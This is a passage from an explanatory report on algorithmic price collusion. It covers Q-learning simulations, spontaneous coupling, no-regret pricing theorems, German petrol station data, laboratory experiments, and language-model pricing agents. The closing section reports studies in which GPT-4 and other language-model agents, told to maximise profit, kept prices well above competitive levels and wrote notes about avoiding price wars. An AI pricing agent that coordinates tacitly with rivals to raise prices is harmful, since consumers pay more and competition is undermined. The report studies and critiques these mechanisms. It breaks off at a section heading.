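Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle at the midpoint of the learning settings tried, or about eight years even if prices change every five minutes. The researchers point out that profits rise much earlier. The Q-learning agents soon earned more than hypothetical agents that explore equally often but otherwise charge the Nash price, though the difference was small at first.

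*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that a real firm couldn't afford so much exploration, and that in many industries the losses would lead to bankruptcy or a change of management. In the standard market the losses would be smaller. Most of the 15 prices are above the Nash price, and Frick puts the profit gain at 40 percent when both firms price at random. By the demand formula, a firm that priced at random while its rival charged the Nash price would earn about 20 percent less than if it also charged the Nash price, and few firms would accept even that loss for years.

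Exploration can also cost firms more than this. In the higher-cost markets that Eschenbaum and colleagues studied, many of the available prices were below the Nash price, and firms earned less than the Nash profit even when both explored. The agents still learned to earn high profits, so the high profits in these studies don't depend on a price grid that makes exploration cheap.

Q-learning is slow largely because it updates one cell of its table per round and treats neighbouring prices as unrelated. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. Frick cites work by Matthias Hettich in which a deep Q-network sped up learning in the standard market, but not by enough to make collusion commercially plausible.

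Frick's own agents use soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates how profitable each price would be in each situation, and the actor uses these estimates to set prices. The agents can charge any price within a range, learn repeatedly from stored records of past rounds, and can explore more in situations they have learned less about. They maximise average profit per round, so they have no discount factor.

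They took about 50,000 rounds to train, which is still nearly six years at one price change an hour. They earned much less than Q-learning agents. Across 100 runs, their profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, which is below what two firms would earn by pricing at random. With three firms, the average was about 25 percent. With four, the agents needed about 100,000 rounds before a substantial share of price cuts became unprofitable.

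Frick's finding that 36 percent of one-round price cuts were unprofitable is weaker evidence of punishment than it appears, because a cut can be unprofitable without being punished. Near the Nash price, a firm has almost nothing to gain from a cut even if its rival never responds. Prices were still close to that level after 10,000 rounds of training, when the share of unprofitable cuts was 41 percent. The share fell to 29 percent after 30,000 rounds and then rose to 36 percent. The abstract also describes the 36 percent as a share of simulations, but the results section counts each agent's test separately, with two agents per run.

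Frick also notes that when price cuts were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. That figure is an average over 100 rounds, and the cut occurs only in the first. If both firms charge about 1.56, which gives a profit gain of 30 percent, and the rival ignores the cut, the best one-round cut raises profit by about 1 percent in that round, or 0.01 percent averaged over 100 rounds. Gains as small as those Frick reports are therefore roughly what one would expect without retaliation.

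The stronger evidence comes from the cases in which the cut lost money. In these cases, the rival lowered its price and both prices then recovered. When the agent repeated these cuts for five rounds, 83 percent of them still lost money. Frick didn't calculate full best responses, which is the test that revealed large profitable deviations in the audit, so it is unclear how well these agents would do against a cleverer opponent.

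Other methods produce high prices with even less sign of deterrence. Luo and colleagues trained agents with the upper confidence bound method, which favours prices that have earned well or that the agent has rarely tried. These agents generally had higher profit gains than Q-learning agents, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a method that developers use to fine-tune language models. Agents trained this way reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months at one price change an hour. They charged high prices whatever their rival did.

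## Can prices stay high without punishment?

An agent that ignores its rival's prices can't punish a price cut, yet Frick's agents trained with proximal policy optimisation ignored rival prices and still kept their own high. Similarly, the agents in Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008) restricted output most when they had no memory and ignored future profits, though output usually stayed above the monopoly level.

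In the 2020 pricing study, by contrast, removing memory left profits only slightly above the competitive benchmark. So a lack of memory doesn't consistently raise or lower prices. The outcome depends on how the agents explore and what they learn from each round.

### Too little exploration

An agent that has rarely tried undercutting may not have learned that it is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that operate batteries in an electricity market. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and the researchers showed that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the cause. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada and co-authors, in later work on pricing, found no supracompetitive prices once Q-learning agents explored enough.

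This explanation doesn't easily account for the 15-price experiments, where longer exploration tended to raise profits. It should have lowered them if agents charged high prices only because they had never properly tested a price cut.

### Learning only about the price just charged

Even an agent that explores can misjudge a price if it updates only the value of the price it has just charged. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, illustrate this with two firms that have no costs and can charge only 0.5 or 2. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower price, all from the cheaper firm, and firms with equal prices split the sales. The profits are:

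| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival charges. Suppose each firm uses a memoryless agent whose only objective is current profit. The agent stores one value for each price, charges the price with the higher value and has a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose also that both agents store a value of 1.00 for the high price, which is the profit it earns when both firms charge it, and 1.05 for the low price, because undercutting has sometimes earned a high profit.

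Both agents therefore switch to the low price and earn 0.625 each. The table below shows what happens to their values if they update only the price they charged, and if they also update the other price with the profit it would have earned against the rival's actual price:

| | Value of low price | Value of high price, updated only when charged | Value of high price, always updated |
|---|---|---|---|
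| Start | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one round | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| After two rounds | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Next price charged | | 2 | 0.5 |

With the first method, the agents return to the high price after two rounds. Its value is still 1.00, from when both agents charged 2, because neither has since learned that charging 2 earns nothing when the rival charges 0.5. With the second method, the value of the high price falls towards zero, and the agents stay at the low price permanently.

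Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared two learning methods in a market with 100 possible prices from 0.01 to 10 and a unit cost of 2. Agents that updated the estimated value of only the price they charged reached supracompetitive prices, while agents that updated the estimates for every price converged on competitive ones. To update every estimate, a firm has to work out what it would have sold at prices it didn't charge, which requires a reasonable model of demand.

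Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism *spontaneous coupling*. The agents explore independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates start to move together. If one agent undercuts, its rival earns nothing at the high price, lowers its estimate of what that price earns and soon follows. Both then learn that the low price earns little when they both charge it, and they return to the high price. An observer would see a price cut, a matching cut and a recovery, although neither agent stores past prices.

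They also calculated how much exploration prevents this. In their main example, two players each decide whether to put two dollars into a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more, but both do better if both contribute. If the agents start with identical values and explore at a constant rate of at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

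they always end up keeping their money. Below that rate, their starting values determine whether they do so or settle into contributing more than half of the time. At $g = 1.8$ the threshold is 67 percent, far above the 10 percent or less that studies typically use. At a rate of 10 percent, lasting cooperation is possible once $g$ exceeds about 1.1. The proof needs identical starting values, but simulations without them gave similar averages, with more erratic paths.

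Starting values may explain the earlier contrast between memoryless agents with optimistic starting values, which kept prices high, and those that explored at random, which ended up near cost. Agents that price at random early on learn that undercutting is profitable, and they can keep setting low prices as exploration fades.

### Identical programs run identical experiments

Some algorithms explore without randomness. The upper confidence bound method, which Luo and colleagues also tested, scores each price by its average past profit plus a bonus that is larger for prices tried less often, and always picks the price with the highest score.

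If two identical copies of this program start together and profits contain no noise, they charge the same price in every round. In the two-price market above, each copy earns 1 at the high price and 0.625 at the low one, so it correctly estimates that the high price has earned more. Neither earns the 1.25 from undercutting, because both copies always try the low price at the same time.

Hansen, Misra and Pai studied this method in a market where the two agents observe their revenues with random error. High prices emerged when the error was small enough for the agents' experiments to become correlated. This differs from coupling, where the agents time their experiments independently and only their estimates become correlated.

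High prices without punishment seem to depend on sellers using the same algorithm. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested several bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit at the price they charged and keep no record of rivals' prices. Most converged to the Nash price, including those that explore at random and Exp3, which gives more weight to prices that have earned well. Prices stayed high when all sellers used the same version of the upper confidence bound method, but much less so with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the Nash level.

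Bichler and colleagues also proved that *mean-based* algorithms, such as Exp3, converge to the Nash price or adjacent prices in standard symmetric markets. A mean-based algorithm almost never charges a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's.

These results are hard to reconcile with spontaneous coupling, which arose among agents that did explore at random. The difference may come from how the agents average past profits. Q-learning with a constant learning rate gives recent profits more weight, so its estimates can swing up and down, while many bandit algorithms weigh all past profits equally. Agents without memory or threats can therefore end up with either high or competitive prices.

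### Mistaking coincidence for a reaction

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) try to remove everything that collusion normally needs. The two firms in their model don't communicate or agree on anything, care only about current profit, and can't use strategies that depend on a long price history. Yet prices repeatedly rise to about the monopoly level.

Each firm considers two models of its rival. In the first, the rival's price doesn't depend on the firm's own price. In the second, the rival's price is a linear function of the firm's own price, with a slope that the firm estimates from past prices. The firm keeps updating this estimate and the weight it gives each model.

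Suppose a firm sells $1 - p_i + 0.5\,p_j$ units at no cost. The Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. If both firms believe their rival responds with a slope of $b$, and these beliefs fit the prices they currently see, both charge

$$p = \frac{1}{1.5 - 0.5\,b}$$

A slope of 0 gives the Nash price, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.80, and a slope of 1 gives exactly the monopoly price. A firm that expects its rival to match every increase thinks it will lose few customers by raising its price.

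Small random shocks constantly move both firms' prices. The shocks are independent, so the estimated slope is normally close to zero, but occasionally they happen to move both prices in the same direction for a while. Both firms then estimate a positive slope and raise their prices, which makes the prices look even more closely linked. This feedback quickly carries prices up to the monopoly level. Once prices stop rising there, the correlation disappears, and the firms undercut each other back down to the Nash price. The price path resembles a price war after a cartel has broken down.

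In one sense the firms are mistaken, because neither reacts the way the other believes. But the data support their mistaken beliefs, and the weight on the second model approaches one. Calvano and colleagues mention a related error in revenue-management software, which other researchers have called "collusion by mistake". Programs that ignore competitors when estimating demand can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

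Cho and Williams's high-price episodes are rare, and become rarer as firms update in smaller steps or more firms compete. The Nash price is the only stable resting point, so an analysis of where prices settle in the long run would miss the episodes.

### Rules that react to rivals

A firm can respond to its rivals without a learning agent by writing a rule that sets its price as a function of theirs. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that the fastest of five large online retailers of allergy medicines reacted quickly to price changes by slower rivals.

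Such reactions can raise prices even when they are purely competitive. This happens in the standard market from the 2020 study if one firm fixes its price and its faster rival always replies with the price that maximises its own profit in that round. The demand formula implies that the slower firm does best at about 1.64, to which the faster one replies with about 1.55. Both prices are above the Nash price of 1.473. The slower firm earns about 0.237 and the faster one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price. The slower firm keeps its price high because it knows its rival would respond to a cut by lowering its own price, even though the rival only maximises current profit.

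In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let both firms choose such rules and occasionally revise them. The rules respond to each other almost instantly, and a firm can probe its rival's rule before choosing its own. If firms can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, there are four possible rules: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, match the rival's price, or charge the other price.

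Always charging the low price can't last as an equilibrium. If firm A uses that rule, firm B can switch to matching A's price without losing profit, since both charge the low price anyway. When A next revises its rule, it can also choose to match, and start at the high price. B follows immediately, and both stay there. With linear or logit demand, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome of the two-price game. With more than two prices, both firms always earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

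The matching rule is a punishment in the sense used here, because it makes undercutting unprofitable. It's also a threat, since the rival can discover it before acting. Unlike in the Q-learning case, a firm chooses the rule and commits to it for a while, so no agent has to learn to punish by trial and error.

### A theorem without threats

The mechanisms described so far involve either a mistake by the learner or a rule that reacts to the rival's latest price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even when both sellers optimise and neither one's algorithm contains a threat.

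Two sellers with no costs each choose from $k$ prices, evenly spaced from $1/k$ to 1. Buyers purchase 1 unit in total from the cheaper seller, or split it between the sellers if prices are equal. The monopoly price is 1, and Nash prices are at most $2/k$, which is close to zero when $k$ is large.

The first seller deploys a *no-regret* algorithm. If $p_t$ is its price in round $t$, $r_t$ its rival's price and $u$ its profit, its regret after $T$ rounds is

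$$R_T = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p,r_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,r_t)$$

A seller's regret $R_T$ is how much more it could have earned over $T$ rounds with the best single price in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if $R_T/T$ goes to zero whatever the rival does. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the second then chooses any algorithm that earns it at least as much as setting prices uniformly at random. By the theorem, both sellers are then guaranteed a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, and the average price stays above a fixed positive level however fine the price grid becomes.

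For example, suppose the second seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first seller then makes a sale at price $p$ with probability $1-p$. Its expected profit, $p(1-p)$, is highest at 0.5, so it must charge about 0.5 in nearly every round to meet the no-regret guarantee. It earns 0.25 on average, and the second seller earns 0.125 from the rounds in which its price is lower. Customers pay an average of 0.375, whereas they would have paid almost nothing if the two sellers had competed.

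The second part of the proof covers every other strategy. If the second seller earns an average of $c$ per round, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of the rounds. The first seller could then have earned an average of at least $c^2/8$ per round by always charging $c/2$, and since it has no regret, it earns about that much or more.

The proof guarantees only about 1 percent of the monopoly revenue to a second seller that prices at random. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the second seller's best fixed mix of prices, the average price was about 0.74 and each seller earned about 0.37.

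On a very fine grid, the second seller achieves this by charging more than $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ from $1/e$ (about 0.37) up to just below 1, where $e$ is about 2.718. The first seller's expected profit is then $p \times 1/(ep) = 1/e$ at every price in this range. Slightly adjusting the second seller's probabilities makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller charges the full price of 1 in about 37 percent of rounds, leaving those sales to the first seller, and undercuts the first seller in the rest.

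### Is either seller making a mistake?

The strongest version of the result requires the first seller's algorithm to have no *swap regret*, meaning that it couldn't have gained, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one price with another. Against such an algorithm, the second seller's fixed mix is a best response among all possible algorithms, and the first seller's algorithm is a best response to the mix (both up to an error that vanishes per round). So neither seller could gain substantially by switching, which contradicts the common view among economists that supracompetitive prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

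The first seller is also hard to blame for its choice of algorithm, because prices would become competitive if both sellers used no-swap-regret algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market also become competitive when both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, although their bound on the time needed is astronomically large even with only 20 possible prices.

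The second seller does have a great deal of regret, which is calculated by holding its rival's past prices fixed. The first seller charged just under 1 in nearly every round, so against those prices the second could have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37 by always charging slightly less. In practice, the first seller's algorithm would have learned to charge less too. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that one way to have regret "is just to be kind of dumb", and that this hasn't historically been illegal.

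It is debatable whether this outcome is free of threats. The second seller never reacts to anything, so it can't threaten. The first seller does react, and sustained undercutting is unattractive because it could lead that seller to lower its prices. But the first seller responds to the long-run pattern of prices, and only because lower prices have become more profitable for it. This is much closer to ordinary competition than to a price war that hurts both sides. The computer scientist Jason Hartline told Quanta Magazine that such cases aren't collusion, because collusion is "a two-way thing" and a single seller must be able to avoid it on its own.

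The theorem is also limited as a model of real markets because it assumes that total sales don't fall when prices rise, that there are only two sellers, and that each seller sees the full probability distribution from which the other draws its prices. The researchers prove a similar result for logit demand, but only if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

### What a forced price cut would show

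Price records alone don't separate these cases from punishment, since coupled agents and Cho and Williams's firms both produce falls and recoveries that look like price wars. A forced one-round cut is more informative, particularly with learning switched off in any Q-learning agents:

| Who cuts its price | How the rival responds | Does the one-round cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless Q-learning agent at a shared high price | No response | Yes |
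| No-regret seller facing a fixed mix of prices | No response | No, it was already best-responding |
| Seller using the fixed mix, undercutting a no-regret seller | Almost no response to a single round | Yes |
| Firm facing a fast matching rule | Matches the cut | No |
| Q-learning agent with memory | Cuts its price, then returns | Usually not |

As the second row shows, an unprofitable price cut is evidence of punishment only if the rival responds and that response causes the loss. If learning is left on, even the memoryless agents in the first row could match a price cut as their estimates adjust.

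The size of the response can also be misleading. After the forced cut to 1.62 in the 2020 study, the rival charged about 1.54, almost exactly the price that would have maximised its current profit. But a firm maximising its current profit would not have been charging 1.78 before the cut, because its most profitable price then was about 1.61.

Varying the agents' patience in a simulation is another way to tell the mechanisms apart. Prices that depend on punishment should fall as agents become less patient. But the exploration threshold for spontaneous coupling doesn't include the discount factor, and the two-price agents above reach high prices while ignoring the future.

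## Do pricing algorithms in real markets retaliate?

Researchers who study real markets can rarely inspect a firm's pricing program or make the firm cut its price. They mostly work from price records and often don't know which firms use an algorithm.

The little that firms disclose suggests that most pricing software doesn't resemble the simulated agents. Werner cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach of companies that supply repricing tools to sellers on platforms such as Amazon. About 27 percent claimed their tools learn by themselves, 56 percent claimed to use some form of AI, and 44 percent used fixed rules or similar methods. These are largely marketing claims, and a tool can learn without using Q-learning. Werner's clearest examples of reinforcement learning come from China, where researchers at Alibaba described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning and a budget hotel group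 uses reinforcement learning to set discounts. Zalando, Zara, Asos and Walmart combine machine learning with other optimisation methods, while Amazon says only that it uses machine learning.

Petrol stations are the best-studied case, but little is known about their software. The Danish supplier a2i Systems has published an outline of an algorithm that collects data on sales, traffic and prices (including rivals' prices), uses a neural network to predict results, and sets prices to meet the station's goals. The outline doesn't mention Q-learning or exploration. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, think the algorithm is closer to passive learning from past data. A program that learns this way and maximises only current profit can't reach a collusive equilibrium, but it is unclear from the outline whether a2i's program also plans ahead. It is also unclear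 whether German stations used it. Harrington (2024) writes that they adopted it widely, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad and colleagues used these records for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to the trade press, algorithmic pricing software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it.

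The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. The number of price changes rose from six to nine a day on average at the stations where that measure shifted, and response time fell from 64 to 54 minutes at those where it shifted.

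Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so comparing them directly with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They assumed that a brand's support makes adoption cheaper but is unrelated to conditions at a particular station. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

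In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the pricing software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 percent. Stations that adopted it but had no rival in their postcode saw no significant change in average margin. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, since better forecasts of demand or costs should have helped stations without rivals too.

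The 38 percent is a rough estimate, because only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes ended up with two adopters. The reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 66 percent. The figure also varies between accounts of the study. The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors put it at 28 percent. Two of the co-authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported an increase of almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations, all of which had adopted. They were summarising the version accepted for publication, which used a somewhat different set of measures to identify adopters. A notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 percent for the same kind of market. The article that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 also reports that margins in these markets rise only if every station adopts.

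Margins took about a year to rise. In the 2021 draft, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, but neither increase was significant at the 5 percent level. After a year they were 3.9 cents higher. Assad and colleagues see this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude, and note that simulated agents also learn slowly. They add that programs that failed to compete would probably have started with high margins and lowered them over time.

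However, a delay doesn't have to come from machine learning. The researchers point out that the human-run vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise prices. The estimate for the period after the first year is also based on few markets, because most stations adopted in 2017 and the data end in 2018.

### Did the stations punish price cuts?

High margins alone don't show retaliation, so the researchers also looked at how stations reacted to each other's price changes. Once two rival stations had both adopted pricing algorithms, the probability that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The increase was 6 points in the first six months and 23 points after a year. Stations didn't become more likely to follow a price rise.

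Undercutting also became rarer. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days. This share fell to roughly zero once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The estimate is imprecise, since the estimated fall of 13 percentage points is larger than the initial share. Assad and colleagues conclude that each algorithm learned from the other's responses not to undercut, because the rival always follows a price cut and makes it unprofitable.

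The faster price cuts are retaliation in the sense used here. But response time was also one of the measures used to identify adopters, so a station that began following its rivals faster for any reason was more likely to be classified as an adopter. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. When a single station adopted, the five-minute response rate rose by only about 2 points in the first year, and margins still increased when the researchers left response time out of their definition of adoption.

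The evidence that this retaliation deterred undercutting is indirect. Without sales data, the researchers couldn't calculate whether a price cut lost money. A competitive station would also often follow a rival's cut, and the study doesn't show that stations started price wars like those of the Q-learning agents. Still, fast matching reduces the gain from undercutting, because a station whose rival follows within five minutes has only that long to attract extra customers. The drop in undercutting fits this explanation.

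Price matching doesn't have to be learned, either. In 2015 Shell guaranteed loyalty-card customers in Germany that its stations would match, within 30 minutes, the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards. Assad and colleagues got similar results for margins when they excluded markets with Shell stations, so the guarantee doesn't explain their findings. But it shows that a simple rule written by people can react to price cuts much as a trained program might, and researchers can't tell the two apart from price records alone.

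Clark and Ershov call the response only "somewhat analogous" to trigger punishments or price matching. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) goes further and says the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The data support the findings of higher margins and faster matching, but they don't show what the algorithms learned or whether they learned the matching at all.

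### Rules that online sellers write

The online retailers that Brown and MacKay studied in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* changed their prices at regular intervals, ranging from less than an hour to a week. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown add that the faster retailers charged substantially less than their slower rivals.

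This is good evidence of fast reactions. The claim that such reactions raise prices for everyone comes from the researchers' model, in which the faster firm's response is ordinary competition, not punishment. The model doesn't seem to fit German petrol stations. It predicts that margins rise when only one of two firms gets faster software, but Assad and colleagues found no such rise, even for the station without the software.

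Smaller sellers can also automate their reactions. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* reports that third-party tools commonly offer this to sellers on the big platforms. Werner cites Musolff's work on Amazon sellers who use such tools and choose the rules themselves. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the repricing patterns Musolff found as consistent with tacit collusion.

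A seller's rule might match the cheapest rival or undercut it slightly. A resetting rule also raises the price from time to time. If the rivals' programs are set to stay just below the seller's price, they raise their prices too, and the undercutting starts again from a higher level. Routine undercutting and programmed increases thus produce a price record that resembles a series of price wars and recoveries. Prices fall without anyone deviating, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift, a deviation triggers the low-price round. Resetting can therefore keep average prices high without punishing anyone.

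Simple rules can also interact in ways that help neither seller. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for about $24 million.

### People against a trained algorithm

In the laboratory, researchers know exactly how an algorithm retaliates and can see whether the retaliation deters people. In Werner's experiment, firms with no costs sold identical products to 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4. The competitive benchmark price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. The algorithm had trained against copies of itself and no longer learned. It played a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. If any firm left the monopoly price, the algorithm charged 1 until all firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

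A person who understood this rule could charge 3 whenever the algorithm charged 4, join it at 1 in the next round, and repeat. Whether this pays depends on the number of firms:

| Profit per round for the person | One algorithm as rival | Two algorithms as rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Person charges 3, algorithms charge 4 | 180 | 180 |
| Everyone charges 1 | 30 | 20 |
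| Average from alternating between 3 and 1 | 105 | 100 |

The same retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable against one algorithm but not against two, because a firm that shares the market with two others has less profit to lose. But Werner estimates that 29 percent of people alternated in both cases. The share who always cooperated was 61 percent against one algorithm and 48 percent against two. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points, but they don't suggest that people undercut mainly when it was profitable.

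Average prices varied with the mix of people and algorithms:

| Firms in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference to prices, but replacing both raised them sharply. This resembles the German pattern, though nobody knows whether the stations' software used a similar strategy. With three firms, a single algorithm lowered prices, because the two people had to cooperate with it at the same time and usually failed. People also improved with practice, and in their third and last game, groups of three people averaged 2.40, about the same as three algorithms.

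### When people can choose the algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used the same algorithm and two-firm market, but let people decide whether to use the algorithm. Of their 300 participants, 100 always set their own prices. Another 100 could let the algorithm set prices at the start of each of five games, and the other 100 could ask for its recommendations and override them. Everyone first practised against the algorithm, and those who could use it also saw how it had performed in Werner's experiment. Its retaliation was a threat in the sense used here, because people could know about it before they acted.

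On average, 53 percent of participants who could hand over pricing to a collusive algorithm did so, and 82 percent of those who could ask it for recommendations did. Both shares fell over time. Access to the algorithm made the markets more competitive. In the last game, the average price was about 3.1 among participants without it, 2.7 among those who could hand over pricing and 2.2 among those who could get recommendations.

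When both participants let the algorithm set their prices, the price was always 4. But in mixed markets, where only one did, about 35 percent of the opponents used the alternating strategy, and only 27 percent always cooperated. Compared with cooperating, perfect alternation costs the opponent 15 per round and the algorithm's user 105. In practice, users who faced this strategy earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 for other users in mixed markets. Normann and colleagues argue that the opponents who alternated understood the algorithm well enough and wanted to beat its user, even if it reduced their own profit. The undercutting made people less willing to use the algorithm in later games.

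Recommendations failed for another reason. After a price cut, the algorithm kept recommending a price of 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round. Participants charged more than 1 in 32 to 43 percent of cases, which prolonged the punishment. Punishment lasted almost two rounds on average, but the first punishment phase lasted 21 rounds in at least one market. Normann and colleagues suggest that people may have lost trust in the advice when it seemed unprofitable.

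The two experiments show that the algorithm clearly retaliates but only partly deters people from undercutting it, even when undercutting is unprofitable and people have practised against the algorithm. Firms may respond more to lost profit than laboratory participants do, since a manager usually gains little from beating a rival if it lowers the company's own profit. A real algorithm might also keep learning and stop cooperating with an opponent that repeatedly exploits it.

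## Do language-model agents threaten and punish rivals?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can set prices in a market it has never trained in because it has already learned from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Retaliation can influence a Q-learning agent only after the agent has experienced it, but a language model may keep its price high because it predicts a price war, even if its rival would never start one. If two models can exchange messages, one can also send the other a message stating what will follow a price cut.

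Some firms already use language models for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters of generative pricing tools. But the evidence on how language models treat rivals comes from simulations.

### Prices in the standard market

Fish and colleagues put two language-model agents in the market from the 2020 Q-learning study. In each round an agent sees up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. The researchers don't tell it the demand formula or that its rival is a computer program, and the agents can't communicate.

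The study compared two prompts, the written instructions that an agent receives. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first, P1, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The study ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds for each prompt with GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

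Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. With P1, profits were close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With P2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, between the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925, and the profit gain was about 55 percent. When asked, agents with either prompt said in all 20 trials that lower prices sell more, so they didn't need that information from P2.

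The researchers repeated the P1 test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. The average price was 1.79, but the profit gain was only about 43 percent. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have had a profit gain of nearly 90 percent, so prices must have varied a lot between firms, rounds or sessions. High average prices in these markets don't necessarily mean the agents coordinated well.

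Results also depend on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but the average price under P2 was below the Nash price. The two firms' average prices were close in most sessions, which Garra takes as a sign that the firms tracked each other, though if they did, it was often at competitive prices.

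Some of the best evidence that Q-learning agents punish rivals was that prices fell when the agents cared less about the future. Fish and colleagues ran a similar test on language-model agents by rewriting the prompt P2 to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 over 12 sessions. This is weak evidence against punishment, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and at that value a short price war can easily deter a price cut. The new prompt also made the agents' notes 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

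### Do written fears of a price war raise prices?

Researchers can use the notes that agents write to themselves to test whether the prospect of retaliation influences them. Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Software that compares sentences by meaning classed 221 of these as expressing a desire to avoid one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given P1, the prompt that led to higher prices.

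To test for cause and effect, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished session, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes and let it set its price again. They did this with each of three such sentences, in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 sessions, for both agents. The 3,024 new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals. The increase was 0.058 in P2 sessions but only 0.020 in P1 sessions, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

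The content of the inserted sentences affected prices, although deleting the other notes may have affected them too. When the researchers deleted the same notes but inserted sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038.

It is less clear whether the fear of a price war mattered, because all three sentences also included pricing advice. One included "Avoid drastic price drops", and another included a warning against constant undercutting. An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it ignored the danger of a price war. Comparing the original sentences with versions that give the same advice but omit the price war would separate the two effects.

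The result does show that what an agent writes in its plan can change its next price. The effect is modest, at less than a fifth of the gap between the average P2 price and the Nash price, and it covers only one price choice early in a session. Sentences about price wars were also rare, at less than 0.3 percent of the total.

### Do the agents answer a price cut?

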